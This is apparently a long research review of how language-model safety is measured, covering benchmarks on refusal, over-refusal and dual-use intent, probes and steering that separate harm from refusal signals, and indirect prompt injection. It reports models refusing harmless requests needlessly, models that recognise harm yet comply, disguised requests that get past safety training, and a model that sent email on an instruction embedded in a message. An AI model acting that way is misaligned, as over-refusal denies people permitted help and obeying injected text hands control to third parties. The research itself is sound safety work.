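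Measured refusal rates depend on how refusals are counted. Software that looks for typical opening phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate over all the prompts at 32.8%, but grading the whole answer gave 20.9%, because the model often begins with a refusal and then answers. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) compared seven automatic graders on 2,250 XSTest answers. The best agreed with human labels 95.1% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 97.9% of the time. The best grader's error rate of about 5% is larger than any XSTest figure in the table, so the differences in that column mean little, even though Jordan counted a refusal only when two graders agreed.

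A model that refuses nothing also has a low refusal rate. So *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests 19 models on biological research prompts, also uses Youden's J, the share of harmful requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses 90% of both has a J of 0, while one that refuses 60% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has a J of 0.55.

### One task, three purposes

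*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task fixed and changes only the purpose. Each of its 115 sets contains a benign version of a request, a malicious version and a dual-use version that leaves the purpose open. Each set also has four paraphrases of the dual-use version, which makes seven prompts per set and 805 in total. The sets cover seven kinds of harm, such as fraud and misuse of private data, and six kinds of help, such as explaining, planning and troubleshooting.

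GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts from abstract summaries of tasks, many of which came from an existing safety dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the versions in a set matched in task and level of detail, and GPT-5.4 rewrote prompts whose intent was too obvious or not obvious enough. Four computer science students then reviewed the sets. They agreed that the versions in each set shared a topic, and they accepted the dual-use prompt as ambiguous in 97.8% of their judgements.

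Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the answers of 20 models. Each answer gets a safety score S, which is 1 if it is safe and 0 if not, and a helpfulness score H between 0 and 1. Its utility is

U = S × H

so an unsafe answer has no utility, however helpful it is. OpenAI's safe-completion reward has the same form but allows degrees of safety. The triplet safety of a set is

S(benign) × S(dual-use) × S(malicious)

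which is 1 only if all three answers are safe. Worst-case utility is the lower of the benign and dual-use utilities. It leaves out the malicious version, since there is often little that a model can safely do for a malicious user.

Suppose the task is to open a squeaky biscuit tin quietly. In the benign version, a parent doesn't want to wake a baby. In the dual-use version, the user gives no reason. In the malicious version, the user wants to take a flatmate's biscuits unnoticed. Both models below help the parent fully and only tell the malicious user to ask the flatmate for a biscuit. In the dual-use version, Model A adds a tip on rearranging the biscuits so that nobody misses any, which the grader counts as unsafe. Model B gives a shorter answer without the tip.

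| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign: S × H | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Dual-use: S × H | 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 0.67 = 0.67 |
| Malicious: S × H | 1 × 0.33 = 0.33 | 1 × 0.33 = 0.33 |
| Mean safety | 0.67 | 1 |
| Triplet safety | 0 | 1 |
| Mean utility | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Worst-case utility | 0 | 0.67 |

Model A has a mean safety of two-thirds but fails the set. Triplet safety can never exceed mean safety, so a gap between them is partly due to how they are defined. Comparing models is more informative. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety, so its unsafe answers were concentrated in fewer sets.

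High triplet safety does not prove that a model detects intent. A model that refuses everything scores 1, as does a model that gives everyone the same cautious answer. Refusing everything lowers the utility scores, but treating everyone alike barely lowers them if the shared answer is safe and useful. A more direct test of whether a model tracks intent would compare how much it helps with the benign and malicious versions of the same task.

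### Where the models lost points

GPT-5.4 had the highest mean utility, 0.56, and the average over all models was 0.42. Most of the avoidable loss came from dual-use requests, where utility averaged 0.48. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version safely, the dual-use answer had only 0.04 less utility. Models therefore lost utility on dual-use requests mainly by giving unsafe answers, and much less by being too cautious.

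Triplet safety was highest for requests for plans and procedures and for topics such as weapons and harassment, where the danger is easy to see. It was lower for explanations and troubleshooting, where harmful information can appear as a mechanism or a diagnosis. It was also low for hazardous substances and private data.

Uppaal and colleagues also sorted the dual-use answers by the kind of help they gave. Outright refusals were very rare.

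| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original request | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

An answer without practical steps can evidently still be unsafe, because a general account can reveal a weak point. Uppaal and colleagues recommend turning the request into a safer task instead. The table only partly supports this. Models could answer each request in any way, and they may have given high-level answers to the most dangerous ones, which would raise the unsafe rate for those answers. A fair comparison would have the same model answer the same request in each way.

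### Rewording an ambiguous request

Each set has five wordings of the dual-use request. On average, models answered all five safely in 53% of the sets and all five unsafely in 21%. In the other 25%, they gave both safe and unsafe answers. The purpose was equally unclear in all five wordings, so the mixed results look like prompt sensitivity that affects safety.

Chance could produce many of these flips. If a model answered safely 95% of the time, about 23% of sets would contain a flip even with five identical wordings. Fifteen of the 20 models ran on online services at their default sampling settings. Jordan's results confirm that repetition alone can change a refusal. When he retried refused prompts four more times, leaving out the clearly harmful ones, 2–15% got both refusals and answers. More lenient ways of counting disputed answers raised this to 22–35%.

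The other five models used greedy decoding, so random sampling cannot explain their variation. Uppaal and colleagues chart each model's flips and report how far its utility ranged across the five wordings. The gap between the best and worst answer averaged 0.28 for the five greedy models and 0.29 for the 15 others. If sampling caused most of the variation, the greedy models should have been much steadier. Wording therefore probably matters a lot, although the two groups contain different models and the grader's inconsistency may add to both figures. Repeating each wording several times would show how many flips are due to chance.

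A more serious problem is that the grader, Claude, rated answers to dual-use requests as less harmful than people did. Four people scored 120 answers for harm from 0 to 3, and Claude's scores for the dual-use answers were on average 0.71 points lower than theirs. For answers to benign and malicious requests, the difference was only 0.08. The models' answers to dual-use requests may therefore be less safe than the results suggest.

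Some of the rankings are also doubtful. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and came first, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers and tied for second. They may simply be the best models, but a test with another writer and grader would be more convincing. The three lowest scores went to Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 32B and a small DeepSeek model, which can all reason at length before answering. They were limited to 1,000 tokens, compared with 4,096 for the online models, and may have used much of that on reasoning.

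The synthetic prompts generated with GPT-5.4 were meant to differ only in purpose, but real users with different purposes also write differently, give different background and ask different follow-up questions. The test removes these clues to isolate intent, so it doesn't measure how well a model would use them in a real conversation.

### Missing the risk or breaking the limit

A model may answer unsafely because it missed the risk, or it may have recognised the risk and answered anyway. To separate these cases, Uppaal and colleagues showed each model the dual-use requests it had answered unsafely, without its earlier answers, and asked whether the right response to each was an unrestricted answer, a constrained answer or a refusal.

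Choosing an unrestricted answer counted as a detection failure. Choosing a constrained answer or a refusal counted as an execution failure, because the model could name a suitable limit but had not kept to it. Both were common, in proportions that varied widely between models. GPT-5.4's failures were more often execution failures. Models with similar overall safety could fail for different reasons, so the same remedy may not work for all of them.

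Execution failures are evidence that the problem is not simply an inability to recognise harm, but the method probably overstates how common these failures are. Asking a model which response is appropriate hints that the request may be risky, and the model may notice the danger only after this hint. Two of the three options also count as execution failures, so a model that chose at random would appear to recognise the risk two thirds of the time. The many unsafe high-level answers also suggest that some models may have tried to limit their original answer but misjudged which details were dangerous. Measurements of models' internal activity avoid the hint and have found separate signals for harm and refusal.

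### Understanding ordinary purposes

A model that often misunderstands what people want would presumably also miss malicious purposes. *IntentGrasp* (Yin, Li and Carenini, 2026) tests how well models understand intent in general, using multiple-choice questions made from 49 existing datasets. The questions cover, for example, what a bank customer wants, why a scientist cites a paper or what a social media post is meant to achieve. The main test has 12,909 questions, most of them with up to ten options and one correct answer.

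Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.7%, Claude Opus 4.7 57.3% and GPT-5.4 50.7%. Yin and colleagues estimated the human score at 81.1% from published human scores and annotator agreement rates, but many of the datasets provide neither.

On a harder set of 470 questions, 17 of the 20 models scored below the 15.2% expected from guessing. The way the questions were selected explains much of this. Yin and colleagues chose questions that all 11 open models had got wrong on their first run, so those models were bound to score badly. Selecting this way also favours questions with wrong or debatable answer keys, on which the commercial models would do badly too. The order of the options also affected scores, as Llama 3.3 70B scored 0% with the original order and between 5% and 6% when the same options were reordered.

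Only 11.7% of the main questions in *IntentGrasp* involve offensive or harmful content, and the open models did slightly better on these (41.7% on average) than on the rest (38.9%). Much of this material is hate speech or disinformation, where the task is to interpret what someone has already written, not to recognise that a person asking for help has a harmful purpose.

A training experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests that recognizing everyday purposes and recognizing malice are partly separate skills. Training Qwen3 4B on examples from all 12 subject areas raised its score on toxic speech, the area closest to malice, from 42.3% to 74.3%. Training it on only the other 11 areas raised that score by just 2.1 points. Some of the larger gain may come from learning how annotators used the labels in the toxic speech datasets.

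### Judging a request by its consequences

Tests can judge an answer by what it could enable, as OpenAI's safe-completion training does. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) builds each request from a background sentence, which gives the context and the user's intent, and a question. The background sounds either alarming or innocent, and a full answer to the question would be either harmful or harmless. The 600 requests, 150 for each of the four combinations, cover subjects such as finance, biotechnology and lock-picking.

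Cases where the background and the question conflict are the informative ones. A model that relies on tone will answer a harmful question after an innocent background and refuse a harmless question after an alarming one. The last column gives Youden's J, calculated from the rates of these two errors.

| Model | Answered harmful question | Refused harmless question | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 20% | 38% | 0.42 |
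| GPT-OSS 20B | 17% | 46% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 43% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 18% | 57% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18% | 65% | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69% | 18% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 84% | 9% | 0.08 |

Models that made few errors of one kind usually made many of the other. Wu and colleagues call the problem "consequence-blindness", but the term is too strong. A model that went only by the background would have a J of −1, and one that refused at random would have a J of 0. All 12 models score above 0, so each responds more to the consequences than to the misleading tone, though often only slightly more.

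This test and *OpenSafeIntent* set different standards for a good model. Uppaal and colleagues want the model's help to change when the user's purpose changes. Wu and colleagues put the purpose in the background sentence and count it as an error if a model refuses a harmless question because of that sentence. But if a user announces a plan to hurt someone and then asks something trivial, refusing may be reasonable, and OpenAI's policy would require it. Some of the refusals listed as needless in the table may therefore be defensible. This objection applies less to the harmful questions with innocent backgrounds.

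### Whether reasoning first helps

Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 7B on about 4,000 answers, each preceded by reasoning about consequences. For comparison, they trained it on similar data with general safety reasoning and on answers without reasoning.

| Training | Answered harmful question | Refused harmless question | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 26% | 0.13 |
| Answers without reasoning | 15% | 69% | 0.16 |
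| General safety reasoning | 20% | 55% | 0.26 |
| Reasoning about consequences | 17% | 53% | 0.30 |

Training on answers without reasoning mostly made the model refuse more questions, both harmful and harmless. Training on answers with reasoning made it better at telling the two apart, and a Mistral model showed the same pattern. Reasoning about consequences worked only slightly better than general safety reasoning. Even the best version refused twice as many harmless questions in this test as the model did before this training, although it refused fewer on XSTest.

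Ordinary reasoning training seems to change how readily a model refuses without reliably improving its judgement. The Thinking version of Qwen3 30B answered about as many harmful questions as the Instruct version but refused many more harmless ones. DeepSeek's reasoning version of Llama 8B, by contrast, answered most of the harmful questions.

*IntentGrasp* found that, in everyday cases, asking two Qwen3 models to think step by step raised their scores by 2 to 4 points, and asking them to analyse the intent added less than a point more. *COINBench* (2026) found that reasoning models were better on average at working out what consumers want from online discussions of products. Neither result concerns malicious users. Ferrao and colleagues found that guard models, which do have to recognise malice, classify requests better when trained to state the user's intent.

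A model can also recognise malice and still give a harmful answer. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) found this in seven open reasoning models, which could identify harmful requests when asked to classify them. Telling a model to analyse the intent first did not always help. In one case, the model wrote that it would not respond if the request was harmful, recognised that it was, and then worked out an answer. The paper attributes this to a habit of reasoning towards a solution whatever the task.

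These results are compatible if the effect of reasoning depends on whether training connects it to the model's decision. Wu and colleagues' examples made that connection, since each ended in a safe response that followed from the reasoning. Training that rewards only correct solutions does not reward a model for stopping when its reasoning identifies harm. The evidence comes mostly from open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The most direct test would be to run a leading commercial model with and without reasoning on requests that differ only in purpose, but none of these studies did this.

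## Measurements inside the network of harm and refusal

When a model helps with a harmful request, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and complied anyway. The answer looks the same in both cases, but *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the remedies differ. A model that does not detect the harm needs more or better safety data, while one that detects it needs a stronger link between that signal and refusal. Recording hidden states while a model reads a request can help distinguish the two cases without asking a follow-up question that hints at risk, as Uppaal and colleagues did.

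### Finding a direction and testing it

The usual method starts with a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. Researchers record the hidden state for each request at the same layer and token position, average the states within each set, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean hidden state (harmful) − mean hidden state (harmless)

They usually scale v to length 1. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the harmful requests average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0) and the direction is (1, 0). To score a new request, they multiply each number in its hidden state by the matching number in the direction and add the results. A state of (4, 7) scores 4 × 1 + 7 × 0 = 4, which is closer to the harmful average of 5 than to the harmless average of 1. The second number doesn't affect the score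 because it is the same in both averages.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain something that separates the two sets. It does not show that the model uses this information, or that the information concerns harm rather than some other difference between the sets. Researchers test whether the model uses it by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden states and checking whether the output changes as predicted. They should also try random directions of the same length, since any large disturbance may change the output.

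In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues reported that one direction largely determines whether a chat model refuses. Other researchers often assumed that this direction also represents harm.

### Two signals at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that assumption by comparing two token positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few marker tokens later, just before the answer begins. The model has read the entire request by the first position, so any difference between the two comes from the model's processing and not from new content.

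The researchers used plain requests without any disguise, and grouped them by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones served as reference groups. Harm and refusal coincide in both, so only the model's mistakes can show which of the two a position represents:

| Request | Nearer reference group at the end of the request | Nearer reference group at the end of the prompt |
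|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the request, the hidden states tended to group by whether the request was harmful, whatever the model did next. By the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, they grouped by whether the model refused. So when these models complied with a harmful request, their hidden states had often already encoded the harm. Of the positions that Zhao and colleagues examined, the last token of the request was the only one where the hidden states grouped by harm in every model. The harm and refusal directions also have little in common, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

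Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the states at the end of the prompt might also represent harm, and that the model may have misjudged these requests by then. Grouping alone cannot rule this out, so they turned to steering.

### Inverting the reply

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering can't show whether the two directions represent different things. The reply-inversion test uses a task in which harm and refusal lead to different words. The prompt states what a user wants and asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Judging a request harmful therefore leads to a word of agreement, while a tendency to produce words of refusal still favours "No".

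In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model should answer "Certainly" if a request is harmful and "No" if it is harmless. When a user wants to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". When a user wants to make a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes this to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, it should have made "Certainly" more likely. It seems to promote words of refusal instead, even when they mean that a bomb is harmless.

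A reader of the researchers' online summary pointed out that answering "No" to this question is not the same as declining to help. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may elicit refusal words without representing a decision to decline. The test is therefore better evidence for ruling out interpretations of the refusal direction than for establishing what it represents.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a later replication, had mixed results. Steering along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of judgements by Qwen2.5 14B and 23% by Llama 3.1 8B, but the effect on Llama disappeared in a stricter test that matched the size of the change and included random directions.

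Another method also supports the view that models represent harm and refusal separately. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an extra network to break each hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, harm and refusal involved different features, and the features for harm influenced those for refusal. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that the two signals were also partly distinct over several turns of conversation, and that harm was easier to detect.

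### A detector built on the harm signal

If a model's hidden state indicates that a request is harmful but the model still complies, software can use the hidden state to detect the harm. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that compares the hidden state at the end of a request with those of harmful and harmless requests, then labels the request according to the group it resembles more. They tested it on disguised requests that had got past the models' safety training. With Qwen2, it detected 75% of the harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model with 8 billion parameters.

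Qwen2 refused none of these requests, although it had apparently registered the harm in about three quarters of them. In the other quarter, the signal was too weak to detect or indicated that the request was harmless. The 75% figure does not measure false alarms, because all the persuasion prompts were harmful. Zhao and colleagues report separately that the detector was good at recognising harmless requests that the models had refused by mistake. They also found that when further training made a model accept harmful requests, its harm signal hardly changed.

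*SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that skip some layers to save computation, also found that a model can represent a prompt as harmful without refusing it. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, the hidden state at layer 20 was already on the dangerous side of the probe's boundary, but the model still gave a harmful answer. Later layers could determine whether the model refused.

Reading hidden states is not always better than watching what a model does. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) compared scores from hidden states with scores from behaviour in 60 settings. Hidden states did better in 25 and behaviour in 22, with 13 ties. Hidden states identified harmful input well, but detecting such input does not show that a model behaves safely, a caution that appears in the paper's subtitle.

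### Whether the probes read words or meaning

All this evidence assumes that the probes respond to harm. But harmful requests contain different words from harmless ones, so a probe could score highly by detecting words like "bomb" and "steal". *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports probe accuracy of up to 99%, even where models complied, but high accuracy alone cannot rule out this explanation.

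In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a series of tests to argue against probes. Their probes were more than 98% accurate within a single pair of datasets, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases exceeded 95% in most cases, so the task required almost no understanding.

They then replaced the harmful content of each request and kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that reads harm should label the new requests harmless. Finally, they reworded these harmless requests to change the structure too. The table shows how often the probe was right when it had learned from harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection, and ordinary instructions:

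| Test requests | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful originals | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmless, same structure | 24.4% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| Harmless, reworded | 82.7% | 96.0% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the harmless requests that were structured like harmful ones. They also flagged 40–80% of the harmless XSTest questions, which contain alarming words. On harmful requests from a new dataset, one probe's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It was trained on harmful questions and harmless instructions, but the new harmful requests were mostly instructions, so it may have learned to recognise questions rather than harm.

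A probe can miss information that the model has, because the probe learns whatever separates its training sets most easily, much as guard models learned to look for refusal phrases. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refuses only 10.9% of harmless XSTest questions and Qwen2.5 7B refuses 9.1%. Chat models also refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, which suggests that they use some information that Wang and colleagues' probes missed.

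In *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, Maruyama and Pace report an exploratory analysis of the harm signal throughout the training of OLMo 3 7B. They computed harmfulness directions at 39 stages, from a network with random weights to the finished chat model. They measured each direction by its AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

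The probe's score was already about 0.9 near the start of pretraining, when the network had learned almost nothing. Even random weights turn different words into different hidden states, so a probe can separate prompts by their vocabulary. When a language model reworded the test prompts without changing their meaning, the early scores fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores on the reworded prompts rose unevenly during pretraining and were high again after the later training stages.

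The early result confirms that a probe can score very well without any representation of harm in the network. The rise on reworded prompts suggests that training adds something that depends less on particular words. Harmless prompts structured like harmful ones gave the clearest results, with scores that were about 0.5 to 0.7 for the untrained network and rose more steadily afterwards. In a steering test, directions from the later training stages affected the finished model's refusals much more strongly than directions from late pretraining, which had modest effects.

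A good control therefore compares the probe with a word count, tests it on new wordings, or keeps the request the same and changes only the context. *ObserverBench* (2026) rejected one of its own safety tests because a word count solved it as well as the probe did. The replacement kept the requested action the same and varied only the user's authorisation.

Some of the reliance on words also comes from the models themselves, not from faults in the probes. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) changed single phrases in requests from children, for example from "a good movie" to "an explicit movie", and found significant changes in most models' answers. Copying hidden states between the two versions shifted the models' behaviour most clearly when done in early layers. But "explicit" also changes what the child is asking for, so not every shift is an overreaction to a word.

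### The same message with a different purpose

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, addressed the objection about words with a stricter design, although the purposes were harmless. Each message presents something the sender has made, and its two versions end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." The opening sentence indicates whether the sender is proud of the work and wants recognition, or wants to hear about its flaws.

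Kwon combined 60 objects with eight differently worded openings for each purpose, then trained the probe on seven pairs of openings and tested it on the eighth. The probe read the hidden state just before the reply, after text that was identical for both purposes. A word-count baseline under the same conditions scored 0.48, no better than chance. In Qwen2.5 3B, the probe scored 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24. When Kwon deliberately let the wording reveal the purpose, the probe scored 1.00 at every layer. The gradual rise in the controlled test therefore suggests that the network computes the purpose from the context.

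The probe reached 1.00 in all six models tested, from four families, and 0.99 in two base models. Like the lexical task heads, this signal forms in pretraining, which supports Andreas's argument that a model can learn something about a writer's goals by predicting text.

In a harder version, the sender never stated a preference. The birdhouse was either a birthday present for the sender's mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, or a portfolio piece, which suggests a wish for criticism. The probe scored between 0.87 and 0.95. The word count scored 0.65 here, so the answer was partly predictable from vocabulary. To check that the probe was not just detecting warmth, Kwon trained it on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones. It scored 0.63 to 0.83, above chance but well below the main result.

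Models did not always act on the purpose they represented. Qwen2.5 3B gave unwanted feedback to about a third of the senders who wanted recognition. Three of the six models respected that wish 57–65% of the time, and the other three 82–93%. Stating the sender's purpose raised how often Qwen respected the wish from 65% to 93%, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45%.

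Steering Qwen along a direction closely tied to the intent signal raised the rate to 98%. The evidence that this direction carries intent is less clear than the probe evidence. None of 48 random directions had as large an effect, but the strongest came close. In two of the three models tested, the same steering also removed most of the feedback from replies to people who had asked for it, so it may work partly by suppressing feedback in general. In a second contrast, between wanting support and wanting solutions, random directions changed the replies about as much as the learned one did, and Kwon reports the steering as a failure.

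The study is good evidence that models can infer a user's unstated purpose from context and then not use it in their answers, but it does not establish that this happens when the purpose is malicious. A thief has a reason to remove clues that someone seeking praise for a birdhouse would leave in. Safety training may also make models respond differently to a suspicious purpose than to a wish for praise.

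### What the decision to refuse depends on

A model that represents a harmful purpose will refuse only if its refusal depends on that representation. Reblitz-Richardson asked what share of a model's moral knowledge affects its refusals. He identified directions that separate morally relevant text from neutral text. He then took pairs of matched requests that led to opposite moral judgements, copied part of the internal difference from one request to the other, and measured how far the model's signals for moral judgement and refusal moved. The share is 100% if copying that part moved the signals as far as copying the whole difference did.

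These are the results for OLMo 3 7B, from 42 pairs:

| Moral directions copied | Share of the effect on moral judgement | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% |

Copying more moral content kept changing OLMo's moral judgement, but its effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Copying only the harmfulness direction produced 33% of the full effect on refusal. OLMo's refusals therefore seem to depend on a narrow signal of harm and little on its other representations of right and wrong. However, the sample is small, and a confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero.

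The other models did not all follow this pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, moral content produced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so its refusals draw on moral content broadly. Qwen2.5 7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs for a clear result. GPT-OSS 20B appeared to rely on the harm signal, but that finding rests on correlations. GPT-OSS also reasons in writing before it answers, and changing that reasoning could change its decision. When the researcher inserted an incriminating analysis of seven harmless requests into the reasoning, the model refused all seven.

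This difference may matter for hidden intent. OLMo refused only about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent, while Llama refused nine out of ten in a comparable test. A model whose refusals depend on a narrow signal of harm could easily miss a harmful request in ordinary wording. However, the 17% figure may rest on very few cases, since one refusal in six requests would give the same percentage.

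The parts also form at different stages of training. OLMo's moral directions had almost reached their final pretraining form before safety training began, and later training rotated them once by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had only a weak precursor in the base model, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the final version. OLMo thus gained much of its moral knowledge from predicting internet text, while later training largely created the mechanism that controls refusal. Not every harmful answer from a model of this kind can therefore be attributed to next-token prediction.

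A network may compute a refusal signal that does not affect its answer. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that Llama 3.1 8B rarely refused harmful requests when its hidden states represented a compliant persona. Removing that persona from a late layer restored the refusal rate to 96.8%, close to the normal 97.4%, while removing a random direction made no difference. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern.

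Zhong and Li conclude that the compliant persona keeps the model from expressing a refusal but not from computing one. A missing refusal did not always mean a successful answer, because more than half of Llama's replies under this persona were incoherent or otherwise defective. The persona therefore damaged more than Llama's safety behaviour.

### Harm that registers during the answer

Chua and colleagues extended these measurements from the prompt to the answer. They tested three kinds of disguise on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Before the answer began, the first kind left the harm signal strong but weakened the refusal signal, the pattern Zhao and colleagues had found. The second weakened the harm signal itself. The third weakened both, and the model's hidden states resembled those for harmless requests.

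They then averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the answer. For the first two kinds of disguise, the harm signal was about as strong as in openly harmful answers. So a model could fail to detect the harm in a request but detect it while writing the reply. The refusal signal also rose, but the model kept answering, which fits the finding that safety training mainly affects the start of an answer.

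By that point, the harmful content is in the text the model is processing. The model only has to recognise dangerous material, which is easier than inferring the user's intent from the request. The late signal could help a developer stop a harmful answer, but it is weak evidence that the model had understood the user's purpose.

### Training harm and refusal to rise together

Chua and colleagues designed a training method, HARC, to make the harm signal lead to refusal more reliably. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the hidden state at the end of the request, and p_ref the similarity between the refusal direction and the state at the end of the prompt. For a harmful request, the method adds the penalty

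max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is the level that both signals should reach. If m were 0.5, a request with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 would have a penalty of 0 + 0.4, all of it for the missing refusal signal. For harmless requests, the penalty applies when either signal is positive. A similar penalty covers the start of the answer. The method also includes examples of refusals, as well as a term that keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

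The table compares HARC with ordinary safety training on the same data. The middle columns give the share of disguised harmful requests that led to a harmful answer, and the last column gives the share of harmless XSTest questions refused.

| Model and training | Disguise that weakens both signals | Average of three other disguises | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 35.0% | 45.7% | 10.9% |
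| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary safety training | 45.5% | 5.8% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 29.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no extra training | 41.7% | 70.4% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary safety training | 50.5% | 17.4% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HARC | 34.0% | 6.3% | 2.6% |

Ordinary safety training prevented most harmful answers but made the models refuse more than twice as many harmless questions. HARC reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals, as one would expect if the models already separated harmful from harmless requests and the training improved their use of that distinction. But HARC also included a term that protects harmless answers, which ordinary training lacked, and this may explain some of the difference in needless refusals.

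The comparison also does not isolate the link between harm and refusal, because the penalty has a separate part for each signal and strengthens both. Some requests may now fail to get a harmful answer because the model detects harm better, rather than because it acts more reliably on harm it already detected.

### Where the harm signal is weak

HARC helped least with the disguise that left both signals weak. Chua and colleagues explain that the method amplifies an existing signal, so it can do little when the model treats a request as harmless. After training, the hidden states for these requests still resembled those for harmless ones, both before and during the answer. The signal may still have been present, since HARC cut the rate of harmful answers for this disguise from 68.8% to 24.2% in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. But for the smaller models, "blind" fairly describes many of these failures.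 The researchers leave open how to protect a model that detects no harm in either the request or its own answer.

The signal also varies between kinds of harm. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score of 99% on one benchmark but 83% and 84% on two others. Debatable labels may explain some of that gap, and easy differences in wording may have raised the near-perfect score. In Maruyama and Pace's analysis, the directions for violence and several kinds of crime were similar, but the one for privacy violations differed from them throughout training. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories than refusal directions do. A detector that relies on one general direction could therefore miss privacy violations even if the model represents them. Uppaal and colleagues found low safety for requests about private data,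 but they did not measure hidden states, so it is unknown whether a weak harm signal was the cause.

Most of the harmful requests in these experiments either state a dangerous task openly or disguise one. But when someone asks how to open a car at night without waking the owner, the task is ordinary and only the circumstances suggest theft. To test whether models register that kind of intent, researchers could apply Kwon's design to matched benign and malicious requests and record the hidden states before each answer. If a probe could distinguish the purposes across new wordings and the model still helped both users equally, the model would have registered the intent but failed to act on it. If human readers could distinguish the purposes but no probe could, that would be much better evidence that the model missed the intent than a harmful answer is.

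## Tests of whether models separate instructions from the text they read

So far the harmful purpose has been the user's, but it can also come from a third party who puts a command in a web page, email or file that the model reads for an innocent user. If the model carries out the command, the third party gains some control over the user's assistant. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from a user's own attempt to override a developer's instructions.

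The same fault can appear when nobody means any harm. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a report, and one line of the report asks readers to answer in French. The model should treat that line as part of the text, but it may write the summary in French. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) give an example from a simulated email program in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* A version of Microsoft's Phi-3 had instructions to summarise messages and never act on requests in them. When a coworker's message about a team event asked the reader to confirm receipt by email, the model called the function that sends email.

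A model receives all its text as a single token sequence, so only the role markers and the context indicate whether "answer in French" comes from the user or from a report it is reading. Instruction tuning then rewards the model for following instructions, which in a chat can legitimately appear in the system prompt or almost anywhere in a user's message. Unless the training examples also include commands that the model should ignore, training does little to teach it the difference. Documents often contain text that a model could mistake for the user's instructions, and *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) notes that real failures often come from harmless to-do notes and formatting hints.

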